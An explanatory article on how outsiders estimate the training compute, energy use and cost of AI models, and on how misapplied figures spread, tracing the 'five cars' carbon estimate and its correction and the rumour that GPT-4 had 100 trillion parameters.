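# Published figures for AI training compute, energy and cost: where they come from and how their errors spread

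## How training compute, energy and cost figures are produced

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. OpenAI never published a figure. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware or training compute, which the company attributed to competition and safety.

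Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People outside the companies want to know how much computation this took because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They also want to know how much electricity it used, which affects emissions and the load on power grids, and how much it cost, which determines who can afford to build such models. Some laws now impose duties based on how much computation was used, and some forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from it. Developers mostly keep these numbers to themselves, so the published figures are largely outsiders' calculations. The arithmetic is simple, but several of the inputs are usually guesses.

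A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. People often confuse the two, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for either. Nvidia's V100, a common data-centre chip around 2020, has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in its fastest mode for AI work. At that speed, a single V100 would need more than 5,000 years to perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

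Epoch AI's early guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, lists two more units that cause trouble. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one "multiply-add", so their totals need doubling. Others use petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, a little under 10^20 FLOP.

### Three ways to estimate compute

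If a developer has disclosed the size of a model and the amount of training data, an outsider can count the operations. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. That is the forward pass. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. At every layer this backward pass takes two calculations, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error that it hands to the layer before, and each costs about as much as the forward pass did. Two FLOP forwards and four backwards make six:

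training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so only the parameters in those parts count as active. If the developer runs through the data more than once, the tokens count again each time. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 7 × 10^10 parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 2 × 10^12 tokens. Meta disclosed both numbers, which give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

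The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For the original Transformer of 2017, the design today's language models descend from, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying six by the model's 213 million parameters and its 7.5 × 10^9 training tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, over a third more. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn each word into a row of numbers, because their entries count as parameters but involve no arithmetic. The rule is much more accurate for very large models, where these tables are a small share of the parameters.

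The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A chip reaches its peak only when data arrives as fast as the chip can process it, and in a large cluster the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical of large runs, but published values range from about 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

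Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that explains these methods, contains a worked example for ImageGPT, a picture-completing model that OpenAI built in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took "roughly 2500 V100-days". A day has 86,400 seconds, the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3:

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

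Only the chip-days come from OpenAI. The peak speed comes from Nvidia and applies only if OpenAI trained in a 16-bit number format, which Epoch AI inferred from the date and the size of the company. The utilisation of 0.3 is Epoch AI's judgement, chosen from the bottom of its usual range of 0.3 to 0.4 because the chip's fast mode works fully only with networks of certain dimensions. A utilisation of 0.4 would give 1.1 × 10^22. Not knowing the number format can change an estimate by more than this. The paper on MedBERT, a small medical model, reports one week of training on one V100 but doesn't state the number format or whether the fast mode was used. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details alone could change the answer fourfold.

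Both methods can be applied to Llama 2-70B. Meta disclosed 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, whose peak is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent and gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 8 per cent below the count from parameters and tokens. Matching that count would take a utilisation of about 43 per cent, which is well inside the normal range and so is some evidence that neither disclosure is badly wrong. The same document also gives a total of 3.3 million chip-hours for all sizes of Llama 2 together, and using that total for the largest model nearly doubles its estimated compute.

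For models where Epoch AI could use both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is hard to guess and developers rarely report it. Its database has a utilisation value for 63 of 3,731 models.

Often neither method is possible, because the developer has disclosed neither the model's size and data nor the hardware. The remaining option is benchmark imputation, which infers compute from test scores. For each test, the estimator fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the target model's score. The estimate is the median over all the tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method assumes that the developer turns compute into test scores about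 as efficiently as the comparison models' developers did. Because the estimates already assume a relationship between scores and compute, they can't be used to study that relationship, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such analyses.

Even with all three methods, Epoch AI's database had training-compute figures for only 1,429 of its models in late November 2026, power figures for 783 and cost figures for 225.

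### From chips to electricity

Energy follows from the same chip-hours. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out the usual formula:

energy in kWh = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a data centre draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.1 means cooling and power distribution add a tenth to the energy the computers use. Multiplying the total energy by the carbon intensity of the local grid gives emissions.

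Energy estimates depend heavily on what "watts per processor" includes. AI chips sit in servers along with ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans. Epoch AI accounts for these by multiplying chip power by a server overhead of 1.82, which it took from an Nvidia server holding eight H100 chips. Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kilowatts and the eight chips together at 5.6 kilowatts. For Llama 2-70B, the disclosed 1,720,320 chip-hours support two defensible estimates, one about twice the other. At the A100's rated power of 400 watts, the chips alone would use about 690 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI's power figure for the same run, which includes server overhead and PUE, is 796 kilowatts for 1,000 chips, which gives about 1,370 megawatt-hours over the same chip-hours.

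Both also wrongly assume that the hardware always draws its rated power. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts and a maximum of 8.4 while training a language model, against a rating of 10.2. A stress test of every component barely raised that. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, added power data from runs on several connected servers. They found that even the heaviest training work averaged no more than 76 per cent of the rating, and that estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37 per cent. If Meta's A100 servers also averaged 76 per cent of their rating, which nobody has shown, the 1,370 megawatt-hours would fall to about 1,040. PUE is a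 multiplier on server energy, so any error in server power causes the same percentage error in the estimate of a data centre's overhead.

A power reading is not much use for estimating energy without the run's duration. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, first in batches of 512 images and then in batches of 4,096. The first run's median power draw was a quarter lower, but it took over 26 hours instead of about 5 and used 123 kilowatt-hours instead of 30.

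Direct metering of this kind is rare. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* relies partly on it, but most of its authors worked at Google and could meter Google's processors. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a review of the field, most research on the carbon footprint of training relies on some form of reverse engineering, because researchers lack data on how much power the chips drew. Latif and colleagues add that companies have released less information about hardware and metered energy as AI has turned from a research subject into a product.

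### Two choices behind every cost

The cost of a training run depends on the price assigned to a chip-hour and on which chip-hours count, so even someone with access to all the developer's records could arrive at more than one figure.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compare two prices. The cloud-rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by what a cloud company charges for one. It is simple, but large developers either own their chips or rent them on private terms, so it tends to come out high. The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus energy. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more per dollar, and Cottier and colleagues assume that this happens at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with 72 per cent of its value after twelve months. For runs much shorter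 than a year they use a straight-line version:

amortised hardware cost ≈ chip value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two terms multiply to 0.32, so a chip worth $20,000 when training starts, including its server and network, adds about 74 cents an hour to the cost of the run. Cottier and colleagues found that the rental method gave costs about twice as high, on average, as the amortised method. A third figure, the purchase price of the whole cluster, is ten to a hundred times the amortised cost, because the developer still has the chips when the run is over. It is a fair measure of the capital a newcomer would need, but it overstates what a model cost.

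Nearly all published figures cover only the final training run, which produced the released model. They leave out the earlier experiments, smaller trial models and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2, though they more or less acknowledge that their evidence is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14 per cent to the compute of the main run. Meta put the total cost of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run. For the open model BLOOM, about 63 per cent of the compute went on smaller models. Staff pay is an additional cost on top of compute.

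Which of two models took more compute can depend on whether the figures cover only the final training run or the whole development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more over its whole development, because OpenAI's spending on research compute had grown in between.

The rental cost of a model's whole development is typically more than four times the amortised cost of its final training run, so two analysts can report very different costs for the same model without either making a mistake.

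### How far off a figure may be

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. The labels stand for 90% intervals, ranges that the estimator thinks have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value:

| Label | True value within | Interval around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10^24 to 10^26 |
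| Speculative | about 31 times either way | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals are wide. The top of the interval is nine times the bottom for a "Confident" entry and about a thousand times the bottom for a "Speculative" one. An entry is "Confident" if the developer reported the figure, or if the only unknown is something like utilisation, which usually varies little. "Likely" is for entries such as MedBERT, where a further unknown could change the result severalfold. "Speculative" covers estimates based almost entirely on plausible ranges for hardware and duration, such as GPT-4, the example in Epoch AI's documentation.

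One confidence label covers three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size) and describes the least certain of them. That is usually compute, but a reader cannot always tell whether a poor label applies to the compute figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the labels' numerical intervals to June 2024. Before that, the labels were defined only in words. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, "Speculative" meant an estimate based on several assumptions that could be wrong. Under the same guide, reviewers of new entries should check that values look reasonable and spot-check new contributors, but they are not expected to redo the work. Anyone can report a mistake, and staff then correct the entry or mark it "Wrong" and remove it from the main view. People who return to the database can see the correction, but copies of the old number elsewhere stay unchanged. Epoch AI also puts a small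 question mark beside each speculative model on its public graphs, but people who copy the number tend to omit it.

The interval for an estimate depends on the intervals of its inputs. In the hardware formula, for example, the chip's peak speed may be known, while the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the duration and utilisation by a factor of 1.3 each. If all three errors are in the same direction, the factors multiply to about 2.5. If the errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part. Because the inputs multiply, the combined error is then found by squaring the logarithms of the factors, adding the squares and taking the square root. The natural logarithms are 0.405, 0.262 and 0.262, and their squares add up to 0.302. The square root of that is 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

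The same three uncertainties combine to a factor of 1.7 if the errors are independent and 2.5 if they all run in the same direction, and estimators seldom state which they assume. Independence is plausible when the chip count comes from a supplier, the duration from a release schedule and the utilisation from other companies' papers, but much less plausible when one anonymous person supplied all three. Errors can also offset each other. If the total of chip-hours is firm and only its division into chips and hours is in doubt, overestimating the chips means underestimating the hours, and the product is still correct.

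The sum of squares also means that the largest error dominates. Adding a fourfold uncertainty about the number format, as with MedBERT, raises the combined factor for independent errors from 1.7 to 4.4, only slightly more than the format's own factor of 4. Better data on utilisation would then barely improve the estimate. Cottier and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation as a simulation, repeatedly drawing each input at random from its range. They found that a single amortised cost estimate for a model trained on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, could be off by anything from 0.3 to 4 times. The inputs that mattered most were chip-hours, uncertain by a factor of 3, and the price of the chip, uncertain by a factor of 2, which on their own give a combined factor of 3.7.

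### Kinds of source, and copies of one source

Where the inputs to these calculations come from usually matters more than the formula. Ranked roughly from strongest to weakest evidence, the sources are measurements, developers' disclosures, audited accounts, executives' remarks, leaks, and inferences from other information. The ranking reflects how directly the person behind the number observed it and what they stood to lose by getting it wrong.

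A measurement like the one at Brookhaven has a known instrument and error, but that one covered a single server, and a frontier run uses thousands. A disclosure in a technical paper covers the right run and comes from people who have the logs, but they choose what to include and how precisely to state it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, uses a fairly strict test in which a compute disclosure should cover every stage of the final model's training. For hardware hours, it requires the type of hardware and one significant figure. "Two million GPU-hours" would be precise enough, though the actual number could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 million.

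Audited accounts are harder to fudge than a technical paper. They rank lower here only because they cover everything a company spent in a year, so someone still has to work out one model's share. Executives do speak about single models, but loosely. Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" let Epoch AI estimate its training compute only to within a ninefold range, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Leaks are often far more detailed, but the detail is no evidence of accuracy, since nobody has put their name to it and no one outside can check it. An inference from test scores, or from the chips a company is thought to own, can be no more reliable than the comparison behind it.

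This ranking of sources is not rigid. A leaked internal document may well be more reliable than a boast on a podcast, and a careful inference from two disclosed numbers is more reliable than almost any remark. The ranking is still useful when a number appears in twenty places, because it shows that the main question is what kind of source the number first came from. That earliest document or statement is the root source, and the repetitions add no evidence to it.

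The best study of how repetition is mistaken for evidence comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced a single claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that might address the claim and ended up with 242. He recorded what each paper stated and which papers it cited in support, 675 citations in all, then mapped the papers as a network linked by these citations. A second investigator checked these records for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with original data.

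Ten of the papers whose citations Greenberg compared had tested the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten. By 2007 a reader could follow 220,553 chains of citation in support of the claim and 28 against it. Of the supporting chains, 63 per cent ran through one review article and 95 per cent through four, all by the same research group and none with new data. Greenberg calls this growth of support without new data "amplification". He also found "transmutation", in which papers stated as fact what their sources had offered as a hypothesis. For one part of the claim, 9 of 37 supporting citations led to papers that did not mention the point.

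Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and he had to judge what each passage meant. He also chose a belief whose evidence he had reason to doubt, so his percentages don't show how often this happens. The same mechanism applies to compute figures. One writer can change "Epoch AI estimates" to "GPT-4 required" and drop the uncertainty interval, and the next writer cites the altered version.

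If four independent estimates of the same quantity are each accurate to within a factor of 3, their average (taken on logarithms) is accurate to within a factor of about 1.7. Four articles that repeat one such estimate still give a figure accurate only to within a factor of 3, so treating their agreement as independent evidence overstates the accuracy.

Some copies are harder to spot because they are derived estimates, which are calculated from another estimate and inherit its error. Inflection AI reported that it had trained its model Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI multiplied that share by its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but it recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection had disclosed that much for an earlier, weaker model. If Epoch AI had kept the lower figure, its database entries for both GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 would have depended on the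 same guess about OpenAI's hardware.

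## The estimate that training a model emits as much carbon as five cars

The claim that training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They estimated emissions of 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, of CO2-equivalent for a neural architecture search at Google, in which software trains thousands of variants of a model's design to find a good one. (CO2-equivalent counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) The search started from the Transformer and found a slightly better design, the Evolved Transformer. A developer runs such a search once for a given type of problem and can then train the resulting design many times. The estimate therefore covers developing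 a design, and an ordinary training run emits far less.

### How Strubell and colleagues reached 284 tonnes

Google's paper on the search gave no energy or emissions figures. It did report 979 million training steps, a step being one round of adjustments to a model's parameters. Strubell and colleagues had to turn steps into hours, hours into electricity and electricity into emissions. For the hours, they used the published speed of the larger of the two original Transformers, which had taken 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips:

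979,000,000 × 84 ÷ 300,000 = 274,120 hours on eight P100s

For the electricity, they trained several models on their own hardware for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and arrived at 1.515 kilowatts for an eight-chip machine. They assumed a data centre with a PUE of 1.58, the global average in 2018, and the average American grid, which emitted 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour:

274,120 × 1.515 × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 626,000 pounds

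This is the same as training the larger Transformer 3,263 times. Strubell and colleagues estimated 192 pounds for training it once, 1,438 pounds for Google's language model BERT, and 26 pounds for the smaller Transformer, the smallest workload in the paper.

The same table has a second row for the search, which gives 32,623 hours on a TPU v2, the Google-designed chip that the company had actually used. Google had not published the chip's power draw, so this row has no emissions figure, and only the P100 row had a carbon figure to quote. The TPU row does list a cloud price of $44,000 to $147,000, compared with $943,000 to $3.2 million in the P100 row. That twentyfold gap for the same search might have made a careful reader suspicious.

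The comparison with cars is in a smaller table on the paper's first page. An average car, including fuel, emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, about a fifth of the 626,155 pounds listed for the search. The table puts the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", as a variant of the larger Transformer distinguished only by the words "w/ neural architecture search". A specialist would have understood those words, but other readers had to rely on the heading.

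### From the table to general use

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, says the figure reached the press through a tweet. One of the original study's three authors had publicised it by tweeting a table that included the five-car estimate, and people shared the tweet widely. Anyone who saw only the table missed the assumptions about chips, data centre and grid, which were in the body of the original study.

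MIT Technology Review covered the study on 6 June 2019. Its headline applied the five-car comparison to a single AI model, and the article opened by attributing more than 626,000 pounds of emissions to the training of "several common large AI models". The article mentioned the architecture search only several paragraphs later, where it also reported that training BERT, the highest-emitting model without the search, emitted about 1,400 pounds. A subscription notice on the web page now separates the two passages, so a reader who stops there sees the large number but not the mention of the search.

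Other outlets left the search out of their opening lines. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gave "as much as 284 tonnes" for "training a single AI", and TechRadar's *Training a single AI algorithm emits as much CO2 as five American cars* reported that "a single machine learning algorithm" "can" emit this much. Both presented the figure as an upper limit. An article quoted by Lukas Biewald, who founded the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, also used "can", but it applied the 626,000 pounds, the most extreme case in the paper, to "average, off-the-shelf deep learning software".

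Some outlets garbled the figures. Boing Boing (2019) used a different number from the paper, 78,468 pounds of emissions, and attributed it to "a basic training-and-refinement operation". That number covered six months of work in which Strubell's group trained 4,789 models, and readers pointed out the mismatch in the comments. The German technology site Golem.de, in *Kohlendioxid-Ausstoß*, gave about 280,000 tonnes, probably because it confused kilograms with tonnes, and still equated this with five cars, when it would be about 4,900.

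Forbes repeated the figure in 2020. In December of that year, The Conversation's *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn* stated that training an AI model "generates" as much carbon as building and driving five cars, hedged only with "by some estimates". This wording dropped even the suggestion of an upper limit and applied the claim to AI models in general.

*The Carbon Footprint Of AI* (Buchanan, 2020), a Microsoft blog post from October 2020, repeated the five-car comparison but mentioned the architecture search, which other accounts left out. Stanford HAI's *AI's Carbon Footprint Problem* (2020) led with the figure of 1,400 pounds of emissions for BERT, which is a much better estimate of what training a language model of that period emitted.

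Researchers made the same mistake as the journalists. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), Thompson and colleagues (2020) and Freitag and colleagues (2021) both mistook the search that produced the Evolved Transformer for the model's training. On that reading, one training run needed more than two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Patterson and colleagues also trace a widely read extrapolation in *IEEE Spectrum* to the 2019 study. In it, Thompson's group projected that a future model would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

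### The corrections

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum were the first to revise the number. Their 2020 paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, halved it to 313,078 pounds, about two and a half cars, because Amazon's cloud service had since reported that half its energy was renewable. They did not change the hours or hardware used in the estimate.

The large correction came from Google in April 2021, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Its authors included everyone who had run the search, so they knew what it had done and where. They put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than 284. Their appendices give enough detail to divide up the difference:

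| Change to the 2019 calculation | Estimate falls by a factor of | Emissions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 284 tonnes |
| Smaller Transformer instead of the larger one | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
| Batches of data an eighth of the size | 8 | 15.2 tonnes |
| TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |

The first two changes account for a factor of 18.7. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested candidate designs on a proxy task, a scaled-down version of the real one, and trained only the best at full size. Strubell and colleagues had counted all 979 million steps as full-size steps. The other two changes account for a factor of nearly 5. The TPU v2 did the same work 3.6 times as fast as a P100 while drawing only slightly more power. Google's data centre in Georgia also spent much less energy on cooling and power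 distribution than the average data centre.

The grid explains almost none of the 88-fold gap, because electricity in Georgia was about as carbon-intensive that month as the American average. The gap comes from energy use, which was 7.5 megawatt-hours instead of the estimated 656. Strubell and colleagues' 2020 revision therefore brought their estimate closer to the truth for a reason that did not apply to this search. Not every assumption in the original estimate was too high, since it assumed 189 watts per P100, while Google measured 296 for the larger Transformer once it included everything in the rack.

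Outsiders can check much of this. Google's published paper on the search gives the number of steps and describes the use of a proxy task, but it doesn't give the TPU's power draw, for which Google is the only source. The neglected row in the 2019 paper lists 32,623 TPU hours and lacks only that power figure. Multiplying those hours by Google's 208 watts and keeping the original assumptions about data centre and grid gives 4.6 tonnes, which is within a factor of 1.5 of Google's figure.

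Mistaking the search for a single training run is a second and larger error. Patterson and colleagues report that training the Evolved Transformer once, at the size that matches the larger Transformer's accuracy, takes 120 TPU hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms. The search emitted about 1,300 times as much. As a figure for training this model once, 284 tonnes is therefore too high by a factor of 88 times 1,300, or roughly 120,000.

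Google's researchers also argued that the search had prevented more emissions than it caused. They estimated that training a single chatbot, Meena, with the Evolved Transformer instead of the older design avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted. This assumes that Google would otherwise have trained Meena with the older design, which is plausible but hard to check.

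### Wrong, or misapplied

Google's researchers treat the 284 tonnes as a mistake, but Patterson and colleagues call it "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". In their 2021 paper, they also thank Strubell for suggesting that they cover recent large models, including GPT-3. The tone was worse on Twitter, where Strubell replied to posts by Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research and a co-author of both Google papers. Strubell conceded that Dean's estimates were "technically more correct", but put this down mainly to proprietary information such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centres.

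That defence is about half right. Nobody outside Google could have known the TPU's power draw. But carbon intensity turned out not to matter, and most of the error in the 284 tonnes came from the model size and batch size, which Google had published. Google's researchers admit that their paper scattered these details across several subsections and that its use of a small proxy was easy to miss.

Luccioni and colleagues argue that Strubell and colleagues wrote for specialists who would understand the scope of the estimate, and that the trouble began when others used it to represent AI training in general. This fairly describes what happened in the press, but it omits that some of the people who misread the estimate were specialists, and that the table they read listed the search under "Training one model". It also omits that even a reader who understood the scope would have got the wrong number,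 because a search with small proxies on P100s in an average American data centre would have emitted about 15 tonnes. The discussion of the five cars in *Misinformation by Omission* doesn't mention the 88-fold correction.

Luccioni and colleagues compiled a list of training emissions that range from far below the 2019 estimate to far above it. Google reports that training its Gemma 2 models emitted 1,247.61 tonnes, over four times the 2019 estimate, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, over 40 times as much. These totals each cover several models, but Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, accounts for 8,930 tonnes alone, or about 156 car lifetimes. A very small model from the research institute Ai2 emitted 0.3 tonnes. The five-car figure is therefore far too high for the search it described and for most of the models that people train, and far too low for the largest ones. The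 largest of these models emitted almost 30,000 times as much as the smallest, so no single number of cars could be right for AI models in general.

### Why the correction did not stop the figure

The estimate spread despite early objections. Biewald made the main one in Weights & Biases' *Deep Learning and Climate Change*, which called the paper "thoughtful and measured" but said the search behind the figure was far outside what almost anyone did in practice. A bibliography in Climate Change AI's *Climate Impact Of AI* lists what appears to be the same piece under 24 June 2019, less than three weeks after MIT Technology Review's article. CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019) called for a recalculation that November. Google published its correction 22 months after the original study, and a more public version, Patterson's *Good News About the Carbon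 Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (2022), after 32 months. By then, more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study as a source on AI's emissions, by Google's count. Slides hosted by SLAC (2023), an American research laboratory, give a count of about 1,500 citations. Many of those papers may cite the study for its topic without repeating the number.

Nobody has tested why the correction has spread less widely than the original estimate, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that the correction is harder to repeat. Readers can easily picture five cars, but explaining the correction means covering proxy tasks, batch sizes and two separate errors, and the corrected figure is 3.2 tonnes for a procedure that most readers have never heard of.

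It probably didn't help either that the correction came from Google. In December 2020 the company had, in The Conversation's words, "forced out" an AI ethics researcher, Timnit Gebru, in a dispute over a paper that warned, among other things, about the carbon footprint of language models. Patterson and colleagues list that paper among those that repeated the 2019 estimate. Four months after the dispute, Google announced that the estimate was 88 times too high. The arithmetic holds up, but a sceptical reader had grounds for suspicion. Patterson and colleagues also tied the correction to a forecast that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade. Meta's figures for Llama 3 suggest the opposite for the largest models, as does the title of a later paper, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

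As models grew, the error also came to seem unimportant. There are now true figures for training emissions much larger than 284 tonnes, so the old one no longer looks suspicious. Masley, in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, complains that people still share charts of the 2019 numbers in arguments about today's chatbots, and then adds a much larger estimate for GPT-4. Even the expert page on Strubell at Carnegie Mellon University, where Strubell now works, lists a Popular Mechanics article with the summary that "training a neural network" creates 284 tonnes.

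Perhaps the most important reason is that writers had little to replace it with, since developers disclosed less after 2022. Luccioni and colleagues describe another figure that spread when data was lacking, the claim that a request to ChatGPT uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. They trace it to a remark in early 2023 by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. That October, the researcher Alex de Vries multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten and got about 3 watt-hours. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, the search figure was 14 years old, and he had spoken of cost, which may not correspond to energy. Because the 3 watt-hours was calculated from the tenfold ratio, the two numbers don't support each other,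 though they can appear to.

To see how far this claim had spread, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025. Of these, 53 per cent gave the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and another 22 per cent gave other precise figures, probably derived from the same estimate. None of these articles mentioned any uncertainty, and only 5 per cent of the full sample called for caution or more transparency. The five-car comparison appeared in 9 per cent, four years after Google's correction. One author classified the articles. Because the search was about using ChatGPT, the 9 per cent is weak evidence of how often the comparison appears in articles about training, though it is surprisingly high for articles on another subject.

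A developer's own disclosure does not necessarily settle such a question. In 2025 Google published an estimate that a query to its Gemini chatbot uses five drops of water and as much energy as nine seconds of television. In Marketplace's *Is Google being honest about the environmental impacts of its Gemini AI* (2025), Strubell said the estimate might be incomplete.

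## The estimate of GPT-4's training compute

Google eventually published its own records of the architecture search, which established how far off the five-car estimate had been. OpenAI has not published such records for GPT-4. Its March 2023 technical report declined to disclose the training compute, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a May 2024 report on the company's transparency, still quoted that refusal.

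The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is based on what outsiders heard about chips, dates and parameters. Several of those numbers were circulating months before the leak that is usually cited as the source.

### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

People were quoting a size for GPT-4 before OpenAI had built it. In August 2021 the AI chip start-up Cerebras announced a cluster that could run a neural network with 120 trillion connections. In Will Knight's Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years.

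The rumour originated with that remark, which is weak evidence because Feldman was relaying a conversation about a model that did not exist, while promoting hardware for models of almost exactly that size. The largest models of the time had about a trillion parameters. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021), Feldman said the new cluster raised that limit by two orders of magnitude. A customer would need the cluster only if somebody planned to build a model like the GPT-4 he had described.

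*GPT-4*, a newsletter essay published by The Algorithmic Bridge shortly before the model's release, explains how its writer had spread the claim. The writer read Knight's article, thought it was a scoop, and in September 2021 published a piece with the 100 trillion figure in its headline. The piece dropped Feldman's "about", stating that GPT-4 "will have" 100 trillion parameters, and changed "several years" to "a few years". It drew about 100,000 views. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number in an online question-and-answer session, but asked the audience not to pass on what they had heard. The writer published the denial in April 2022 and later added a notice to the 2021 piece.

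It made little difference. On 1 November 2022 a blogger reposted the old piece as *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022). ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, and graphics comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 then spread much faster than before. Two of them got a total of 5 million views on Twitter. The writer had assumed that readers would trace the number to its source and find the notice, but few did. Altman's request for secrecy probably made this worse, because the denial reached the public as hearsay, while the original claim came from a named executive quoted in Wired.

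A short calculation would have cast doubt on the figure of 100 trillion parameters. If all of them were active and OpenAI had trained the model on only the 3 × 10^11 tokens it used for GPT-3, multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 600 times the compute of GPT-3 and over eight times what Epoch AI now estimates for GPT-4. A model of that size would also have needed far more data than GPT-3 to be worth building.

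### What outsiders had worked out by March 2023

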